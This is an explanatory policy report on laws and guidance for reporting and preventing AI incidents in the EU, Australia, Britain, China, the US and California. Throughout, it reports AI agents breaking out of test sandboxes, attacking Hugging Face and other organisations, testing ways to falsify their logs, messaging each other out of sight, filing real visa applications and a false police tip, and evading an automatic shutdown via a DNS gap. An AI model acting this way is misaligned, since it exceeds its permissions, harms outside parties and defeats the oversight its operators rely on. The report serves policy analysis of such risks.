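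Those proceedings might concern risk assessment rather than reporting. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would breach a different duty in Article 55. The Commission could pursue that breach even against a company that had reported everything on time.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

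A company can report an event without being obliged to, so OpenAI's notification doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on whether the Act covered the models, whether its testing exemption applied, and whether the attack caused a listed harm.

The Act regulates companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Of the two models in the test, only GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, and the unreleased research model carried out nearly all of the activity. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it excludes a developer's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The test ended with the models in other companies'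 servers, so it is hard to call it purely internal.

The exemption for testing is the main point of disagreement. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests. He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on the moment when something reaches the market.

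An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

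The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it isn't in the text of Article 2(8). The Commission has two better arguments. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and those duties would mean little if all testing were exempt. The Act's preamble also calls for a report if the "development or use" of a model with systemic risk causes a serious incident, so lawmakers expected some incidents during development. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the EU market, so it wouldn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market. Scannell's reading is strongest for the research model.

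Even if the Act applied, the attack had to cause one of the four harms. The agents acted directly, so causation is easy, but the harm isn't:

- Nobody died or was injured.
- A platform for sharing AI models probably isn't critical infrastructure, and in any case Hugging Face recovered.
- The agents took credentials and some internal data. If these included personal data, the attack may have involved a breach of EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Commission's draft guidance would ask for a large-scale interference, and there is little sign of one.
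- Stolen code and the cost of cleaning up might be serious harm to property, which the Act doesn't define.

The case for a duty to report under the Act alone is therefore arguable but not especially strong. The Code of Practice makes it persuasive, because the Code's list of reportable outcomes includes serious cybersecurity breaches and specifically mentions cyberattacks, and the attack on Hugging Face is hard to describe as anything else. OpenAI had signed the Code. It linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so the five-day deadline would have been July 25.

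OpenAI could reply, correctly, that a voluntary code can't extend a definition in a statute, and a company that hadn't signed the code might well win that argument. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, reaches a similar overall conclusion, that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but future incidents may not be.

Under the same tests, most of the year's other cases less clearly qualify as serious incidents. The table is based on the assumptions that the testing exemption doesn't apply and that the Code's cybersecurity category covers breaches that cause none of the four harms.

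| Case | One of the four harms? | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes |
| RubyGems | Unlikely; the main effect was a pause in new sign-ups | Arguable, if the agents tried to exploit flaws or steal keys |
| German wiki | No | Unlikely |
| Medicare statistics portal | Unlikely; no sign of access to personal data | Arguable, though the victim was outside the EU |
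| Claude's access to three companies | Unclear; depends on what the models reached | Arguable |
| False police tip in Philadelphia | No; nobody acted on it | No |

Hennis reached the same conclusion about the wiki. So the European definition covers the incidents of 2026 somewhat better than California's does, but mostly because of one line in a voluntary code.

### Australia

The Australian government responded to OpenAI's breach of the Medicare statistics portal mainly by complaining. Its existing reporting rules didn't fit the case. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents within 12 hours if the impact is significant and within 72 hours if the impact is smaller. Under the Privacy Act, an organization must notify people when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause them serious harm.

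Both rules put the duty on the organization that was attacked or that held the data, on the assumption that it finds out first. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew weeks before Services Australia did, and the agent apparently reached no personal information. A rule would have helped only if it required the AI's developer to warn the victim as well as a regulator.

European law wouldn't have filled the gap, because the Code of Practice's deadlines are for informing regulators. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI should have told the AI Office in Brussels by August 17, five days after its security team documented it.

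Australia had considered broader rules before the breach. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing and record-keeping. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The Medicare case raises doubts about that choice, because the existing laws did not cover a foreign developer that discovers its own agent has broken into a government server.

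### Britain

British proposals for AI incident reporting date from at least June 2024, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called the lack of a reporting system a gap in the country's regulation of AI. Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. Each can see incidents in its own field, but none is responsible for incidents that fall between fields or come from a general-purpose model.

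The think tank recommended that the government start by collecting reports on its own use of AI in public services, then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. The government would also build a central team to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. This approach would be cheap and would teach officials to handle reports before urgent ones arrived. It would have missed the incidents of 2026, because they came from private developers' tests.

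Hamish Hobbs, the think tank's director of AI policy, told Soares in September 2026 that the incidents showed that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

As introduced in November 2025, the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centers, certain IT suppliers and operators of essential services to notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. It also covers incidents that could have a significant impact but haven't yet had one, which makes it more risk-based than the EU's definition. Training frontier models would not in itself give an AI developer any duty under the bill. If an AI agent attacked a British data center, the data center's operator would report the attack, perhaps without knowing that an AI had carried it out.

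### China

China sets the shortest reporting deadlines of these countries, in its general cybersecurity rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services over one, including companies that offer AI online.

China's rules define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications on them, with negative effects on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human action, a security flaw or a software fault, so an AI system's malfunction could qualify. Operators must report incidents in the top three of four grades. The lowest of these three includes leaks of more than a million people's personal information and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of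 critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four.

If an AI agent used by a Chinese retailer deleted the retailer's order database and caused losses of 6 million yuan, the retailer would have to report this within four hours, even if it didn't know why the agent did it. It would also have to file a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. If a chatbot persuaded a user to take a fatal dose of a drug, China's cybersecurity rules wouldn't apply, because no network or data was harmed, but the death could be a serious incident in the EU.

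The measures also encourage companies to report, because an operator that had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan and reported on time can receive a lighter penalty or none. A first report due within four hours can't contain much analysis, but it alerts the authorities while an attack may still be under way.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI separately require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. Illegal content in China includes political speech, so many of these reports would not concern safety as the term is used elsewhere. The measures also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that a company was still testing internally.

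## The "control incident" in United States federal policy

No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to tell anyone that its agent has escaped from a test or broken into another organization's computers. Since October 2026, the federal government has called such events "control incidents" and has had voluntary guidance on handling them. The term doesn't depend on injury or damage, so it fits the cases of 2026 much better than California's "critical safety incident". A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require reporting, but under a different definition.

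### What the definition covers

The term "SI control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA released on October 16, 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's name for AI. A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts whether or not it affects an outsider.

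This definition depends only on whether an agent breached a limit, so it is neither harm-based nor quite risk-based. Suppose a company lets an agent read its invoices but not pay them. If the agent pays a $90,000 invoice, that is a control incident even if the company owed the money and would have paid it the next day. It is less clear whether paying a $40 invoice would count, because the agencies don't define "significant".

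The limits can be implicit as well as explicit, so a developer can't avoid the definition by forgetting to write down an obvious rule. This matters for cases like the false murder tip, where Anthropic's list of forbidden actions for its model didn't include submitting a form to the police. But the developer also decides, after the event, what its instructions implied.

An NSA press release (2026) describes the term more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. An escape that staff stopped inside the laboratory might not count under that wording, although the guidance plainly includes it. The guidance is the better authority, but companies that read only the press release may report less than the agencies want.

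### What "uninstructed" means

An action is uninstructed if neither the agent's operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Agents choose most of their own steps, so an agent booking a flight will take dozens of uninstructed actions. These aren't control incidents because they breach no limit. Whether an action was uninstructed matters when the agent has breached a limit and someone may have told it to.

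Sometimes the operator's instructions make it unclear whether an agent's actions were uninstructed. OpenAI told the agents in its hacking test to attack only their assigned targets, so the attack on Hugging Face was clearly uninstructed. Anthropic's three cases of unauthorized access are harder to classify. Claude's instructions described the test environment as offline, but an outside evaluator had left it connected to the internet. An agent in that position may attack a real company while believing it is still doing the exercise. The agencies say that a control incident can involve an agent exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error", so the evaluator's mistake doesn't rule one out. It is still debatable, though, whether Claude's actions were uninstructed.

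The exclusion for adversaries covers agents that an attacker has hijacked. If a shopping agent sends its owner's card number to a thief because of instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the agent as having been instructed. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. This distinction is sensible because the remedies differ. A company protects an agent from hijacking mainly by controlling what it reads and whom it obeys, whereas an agent that breaches limits unprompted may need different training or fewer permissions.

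The exclusion is also narrower than it first looks, because the agencies say only that hijacked actions aren't the "primary cause" of a control incident. If the thief asked for the card number and the agent then deleted its own logs to hide the transfer, the deletion could still count as a control incident because nobody directed it.

A company may not know for days whether an attacker was involved. This matters little while the guidance is voluntary, because the company can report the incident before classifying it. But if Congress copied the definition into a statute, a company could delay its report while it looked for an attacker. That would repeat the circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticized in California's SB 53.

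The definition doesn't deal clearly with instructions from ordinary users. Suppose a hospital forbids staff to send patient lists outside its network, and a nurse who wants to finish some work at home asks the hospital's AI agent to email one to her personal account. She isn't the operator, and it would be odd to call her an adversary. Under a literal reading of the definition, the email is therefore uninstructed, even though she asked for it.

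Agents can also instruct each other. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. If that agent were an "adversarial source", the agents that carried out its assignments would have been acting on instructions, and much of the attack would fall outside the definition. The agencies are very unlikely to have intended this. Since the definition refers to "one or more" agents, it makes more sense to judge the group as a whole.

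### The federal near-miss

The agencies define a control near-miss as an event that didn't result in a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The OECD uses "near-miss" for an event that came close to causing harm, whereas a federal near-miss only has to come close to breaching the operator's limits, which can happen much earlier. If an agent escapes its sandbox but does nothing harmful, the event is a control incident under the federal guidance but at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

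OpenAI's early warnings in May 2026 included both a near-miss and a control incident. On May 8, an agent tried to break through to the internet and failed, which is a near-miss. On May 26, agents succeeded, using other people's credentials, which is a control incident. This was about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The message board that agents started building on May 12 is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether OpenAI had at least implicitly limited how its agents could communicate.

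Hoefer argues that near-misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. That is true if companies record near-misses consistently. But "reasonably foreseeable" is open to interpretation, and a developer whose agents probe the limits of their sandbox every day could describe this as a thousand near-misses or as normal behavior.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

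The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

The visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department were a control incident but not an ordinary cyberattack. Hoefer uses the case to show that one can occur without the other, and he is right that a security team watching for intruders would have found nothing.

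The attack on Hugging Face was both a cybersecurity incident for that company, whose credentials and code were stolen, and a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents had gone far outside their assigned task. Hugging Face could see what the intruder took but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could have worked out whose agents they were but hadn't noticed the attack. A government that collected only one kind of report would have missed the evidence held by the other company.

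The agencies' summary overstates the separation between control incidents and cybersecurity incidents. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which they quote, covers events that jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies or "acceptable use policies". Many control incidents involve breaking a security policy, so on a literal reading they are cybersecurity incidents too. Even the visa applications might qualify if they broke the rules for using the State Department's website.

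The table applies both definitions to the two real cases and to three invented ones.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A model files real visa applications instead of practice ones | Yes, if the action is "significant" | Not an intrusion, but possibly a breach of use policies |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A hacker copies a model's weights | No, because no agent acted | Yes |
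| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak a file | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| A warehouse agent drives a robot into an area closed to it | Yes | No, unless it breaks a security policy |

"Control incident" does not cover the theft of weights, which is an important omission if anyone treats it as a general term for AI incidents. The omission also makes the guidance a poor substitute for SB 53's reporting standards, which California can allow federal guidance to replace. The guidance covers agents much more broadly than SB 53 does, but it leaves out people who steal weights and criminals who misuse a model.

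### The reporting stage

The guidance groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is meant for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that some practices may suit companies that only use such agents. The guidance therefore covers outside testing firms as well as developers, which helps with cases like Anthropic's and Google's, where another firm was running the test.

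The last stage has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. The first fills a gap in SB 53, which doesn't require developers to warn victims, even though the victim is usually the one who can change the stolen passwords. In the Medicare case, a company following the guidance would have contacted the Australian agency as part of its response instead of waiting four weeks as OpenAI did. A foreign government might also reasonably expect the company to contact it through more than a general inbox.

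Victims may also be the first to notice a control incident, so the agencies advise developers to set up channels where outsiders can report one. Such a channel would help someone who has found "oai" in the names of hundreds of malicious packages, as happened at RubyGems. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published its disclosure.

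According to Hoefer, the guidance gives companies a way to tell the three agencies that issued it about both control incidents and near-misses. He adds that it calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. Tamper-resistant logs matter more here than after an ordinary software failure, because some of OpenAI's agents had tested ways of falsifying their logs.

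Public disclosure, the last practice in the list, is the most likely to conflict with the others. A detailed account of how an agent escaped helps other developers but may expose a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired. The sensible order is to tell the victim first and publish the technical details after the repair. That can still take only days, as Hugging Face's own disclosure did.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. Its recommendations are all voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking any federal rule, and outsiders may not find out.

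### Severity scores

The agencies say that control incidents vary in severity, depending on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. Some practices may apply only to the more severe incidents. The agencies advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work.

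Until a common scale exists, two companies can score the same event differently. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox, reads a public website and returns. One company might give this a low score because it caused no harm, while another might give it a high score because the agent could have gone anywhere. If the first company reports only its most severe cases, the government will not receive a report of the event and may conclude that the company's sandboxes are better.

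The number of incidents makes a scale more urgent. According to Johnson, many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. The agencies couldn't investigate a thousand escapes individually, and they would probably learn little from most of them. But a scale based only on damage would repeat the mistake in California's law, since the warning incidents of May 2026 did almost no damage. A useful score would also reflect the agent's capabilities, whether it evaded monitoring, and how long it was loose before anyone noticed.

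### How the guidance fits into federal policy

Federal work on AI incidents began before the escapes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to existing incident response doctrine and gave NIST the lead in working with industry on standards and on the equipment response teams carry. NIST held a workshop on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants.

At that workshop, Raunak and Cihon offered a working definition of AI incidents that required the system to have "caused harm". The October guidance dropped this condition for agents that breach their limits. The summer's disclosures probably explain much of the change, because by October officials had seen several serious control failures that caused little harm.

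Some of the workshop's ideas went further than the guidance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggested an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a mandatory repository under federal oversight so that officials could investigate first-hand reports. The repository would directly address the guidance's main weakness, but the federal government hasn't adopted a mandatory one for AI incidents.

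NIST announced Internal Report 8621, its report on the workshop, on November 2. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin that summarizes the findings, the report covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". Future work includes updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Responsibility matters particularly for the control incident because its definition depends on limits set by "the operator". When a testing firm runs a developer's model on a cloud company's computers, it isn't obvious which of the three is the operator.

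The White House has been more forceful. In October its new Super Intelligence Force said, according to Hoefer, that AI companies "must immediately disclose" incidents with their models and quickly repair any damage. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and the police tip. A few days later the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a federal reporting process. The agencies published their guidance the next day.

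"Must" suggests a legal duty, but a task force can't create one just by announcing it. "Immediately" also needs a starting point. If the duty starts when the company discovers an incident, it would have made little difference in the case of the police tip, which Anthropic didn't notice for about ten weeks.

Hoefer notes that the task force is concerned with more kinds of events than the guidance, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A successful jailbreak would interest the task force but usually wouldn't be a control incident, because an adversary directed the model. A company could end up dealing with some officials who want to hear about nearly everything and others who use a narrower definition. Michael's process could resolve this difference by adopting the guidance's terms and adding separate categories for attacks and misuse.

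Federal experience with ordinary cyberattacks suggests that even a mandatory reporting rule can take years to finalize. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the rule will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA had already missed its statutory deadline for the rule. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still awaiting White House review on November 10. Like the British bill, the rule would require the victim of an attack to report it, not the developer whose agent carried it out.

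### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill on AI incidents in Congress is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which appeared seven weeks earlier.

The bill uses California's term, "critical safety incident", but removes most of California's conditions about harm. Any of these would count without anyone being hurt:

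- unauthorized access to a model's weights;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this;
- loss of control of a model.

A fourth category does require harm. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report, whatever its revenue. The deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the discussion draft.

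The bill doesn't define "loss of control", which is its most important ambiguity for the cases of 2026. On the natural reading, an agent that leaves its sandbox against its developer's wishes has escaped the developer's control. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by July 23, three days after it linked the attack to its agents and the day the bill was introduced in the House. It might also have had to report in late May, when agents first reached the internet and an internal team noticed some of the access. That report would have been more useful, because officials would have had about six weeks to ask questions before the attack.

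"Loss of control" seems too strong for the visa applications, because although the model strayed from its task, Anthropic could presumably have stopped it at any time. The guidance's term "control incident" therefore covers more cases of agents exceeding their instructions than the bill does, but fewer cases of stolen weights. A company following both documents would need to check each event against each of them.

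Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security through a confidential system that would also accept submissions from the public. A report would need to include only the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, though later regulations could require more. The Under Secretary would have no power to demand documents or compel testimony, and the bill provides no money for the office. A developer could therefore file on time but give the government little information. The discussion draft protected whistleblowers, who might have provided more, but the bill omits those protections.

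The bill's emergency power is much stronger. If the Secretary of Commerce found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would need a fresh finding. The developer would get an expedited hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations would be a crime.

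"Catastrophic risk" has roughly the same meaning as in SB 53, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The power would therefore have been hard to use against OpenAI in July. The agents had shown that they could attack a real company, but the Secretary would have needed evidence that a much larger disaster was imminent.

Incident reports are also not guaranteed to reach the person who can issue an order. For the largest developers (about five companies), an outside verification organization would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. For all other developers, the Under Secretary would receive the incident reports but would have no duty to pass them on. A short provision requiring the Under Secretary to escalate certain reports would fix this.

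The bill would override state law on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. Developers would have to report more incidents under the federal definition than under the state ones. But the bill does not make the override depend on the federal duties surviving, so if a court struck down those duties and left the override in place, developers might have no duty to report incidents at either level.

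Congress is also considering a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI, according to coverage that Johnson links to. This bill could supply the investigative powers that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Neither bill has become law, and either would have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

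## Rules meant to prevent incidents

Reporting an incident may help prevent later ones, while advance requirements are meant to make incidents rarer or less severe in the first place. So far, few such requirements bind frontier developers in the United States. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed stricter duties, in 2024. After the incidents of 2026, he asked for several of those duties to be revived.

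The table shows where each kind of measure stands for frontier models.

| Measure | Binding law | Vetoed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California's SB 53; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | SB 1047 |
| Testing before release | EU AI Act | SB 1047; California's November 2026 plan |
| Outside audits | Illinois, from 2028 | SB 1047; November plan |
| Security for model weights | EU AI Act | SB 1047 |
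| Ability to shut a model down | None | SB 1047; November plan |
| Government power to halt a model | EU AI Act, for models on the EU market | FRONTIER Act; November plan; a proposed California ballot measure |

### Reasonable care

SB 1047 is still the fullest example of legislation built on prevention. The California Legislature's final text required a developer to take reasonable care to keep its model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This standard comes from negligence law and requires a developer to do what a sensible developer would have done, not to remove all risk.

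The bill listed four things for a court to consider, none of which was decisive: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Critics of such a standard can fairly say that a developer won't know whether it has complied until a court decides. Defenders usually reply that a fixed checklist would be out of date within a year or two, whereas a general duty adapts as the technology changes. But comparing a developer with other companies is a weakness of the standard, because if every laboratory tested its agents in an insecure sandbox, doing so would look normal.

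Many of the duties applied before training began, so they would have been in force during the kind of training and testing that produced most of the incidents of 2026.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and managing serious risks. To write one, the company must decide what it will do about a dangerous model before it has such a model or a launch date to meet. Publishing the plan lets outsiders check whether the company followed it.

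SB 1047 called for a safety and security protocol that described the developer's tests and the conditions under which it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

SB 53 kept the framework requirement but dropped the underlying duty of care. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, lists the framework's main contents as governance structures, alignment with recognized standards, and procedures for identifying, assessing and mitigating major risks.

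SB 53 therefore mostly holds a company to its own promises. If one developer promises to inspect its sandboxes every month but does so only twice a year, and another promises one inspection a year and carries it out, only the first has broken the law, although it inspects twice as often. Critics could object that this rewards vague and modest promises.

In the best reply, Ziosi and colleagues argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench rules that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. The companies have much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards in exchange for evidence that can inform later rules. That was a reasonable plan in 2025, but it depends on the legislature revisiting the subject.

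OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The company's more demanding commitments are in its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI won't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders.

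OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the newer one depends on computing thresholds set by law. It isn't clear that SB 53 would let the state enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. Companies' policies commonly include a promise to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

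### Testing before release

Tests are supposed to reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix the model or keep it private. SB 1047 required a developer to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Within 30 days after the developer first put a model to use, a senior executive had to sign a statement to the attorney general about the risks.

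The bill also required reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it. Traceability can shorten an attack, though not prevent it, by helping the victim work out whom to contact. Hugging Face lacked that information when it knew that an AI agent had broken in.

The EU AI Act requires evaluations, including adversarial tests, for models with systemic risk. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

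One objection to testing is that several incidents in 2026 came from the tests themselves. A good test has to show what a model can do at full strength, so during the test the developer is running the most dangerous version of its model. METR's list of common commitments includes testing in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's abilities, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in ExploitGym to avoid underestimating them.

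SB 1047's ban wouldn't have prevented the ExploitGym test, because it made an exception for "reasonable evaluation", though the state could have argued that a test in a sandbox with known holes wasn't reasonable. Testing less would be a poor response, since the company would then discover the same abilities through its customers. Regulating the test environment as well as the test makes more sense. The rules could cover internet access, monitoring and who can stop a run.

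### Outside audits

An auditor checks whether a company's safeguards exist and work as described. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit, in which the auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's compliance and internal controls, and signed a report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of that report. SB 53 dropped the audit requirement, and the audits required by Illinois don't start until 2028.

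In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom describes both laws as frameworks for the profession, without mentioning any duty for developers to hire auditors.

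Newsom moved toward such a duty on September 18. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines in May and December 2027 for the state to start implementing the two laws. It also gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to study the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits;
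- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

Auditors on site could notice things that an annual audit would miss. OpenAI's warning signs, which included agents leaving notes for one another, appeared between May 8 and July 4. An auditor who came every January would have read about them six months after the attack on Hugging Face, but one on site might have asked about the notes at the time.

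The main worry is that auditors may not be independent. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. State certification and independence standards should help, although the companies would still pay the auditors. Auditors may also lack competence. Outside firms were running the tests in which Gemini and some Claude models got into other companies' computers, in Anthropic's case after the evaluator made a mistake. A state that certifies auditors should check that they can both evaluate a model and contain it.

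### Security for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. The developer can't take the copy back, so nearly all useful protection has to be in place before the theft.

SB 1047 required developers to have reasonable protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification in place before training began. The protections had to be appropriate to the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as a foreign intelligence service. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their own security practices in their frameworks.

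OpenAI's framework, for example, includes encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and limiting what a sandboxed model can send out, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The approval rule means that a thief who bribes or tricks one employee still can't get the weights.

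A company probably can't keep out a determined government for long. Security is still worth requiring, because most thieves aren't governments, and good defenses slow down even a strong attacker and make the attack easier to detect. But security can't stop a developer from deliberately publishing its own weights. SB 1047 dealt with that case through its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

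### The ability to shut a model down

A shutdown mechanism can limit the damage once an incident has started. Under SB 1047, developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they could begin training a covered model. This meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or a power company might depend on the model.

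The bill limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer." Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had feared they would have to switch off copies on strangers' computers. The final text didn't require that, but it also left those copies, and stolen ones, outside the shutdown duty, however dangerous they turned out to be.

A second duty partly filled the gap. The bill required companies that operated large computing clusters to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The companies also had to check such customers' identities and purposes. The bill defined a cluster partly by a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, training a model with 10^26 operations takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. Running a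 finished model takes far less computing power, so the rule would not have covered somebody running a downloaded copy on a modest rack of servers.

The limitation matters less than it seems for the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI controlled the models its agents ran on. Stopping those models would have stopped the agents, though not any programs they had left running on other people's servers.

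The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto "steers clear" of requiring a kill switch, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*. Newsom's order of September 2026 revived the idea. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, attributes the change to public alarm about catastrophic harm and to the cyberattacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Under the order, a verification organization would also keep testing whether the switch worked, which was not part of the 2024 version.

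### OpenAI's training pauses

Two days after Newsom signed the order, one of OpenAI's shutdown mechanisms failed. On September 20, an internal research model was working on a search task using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown didn't happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

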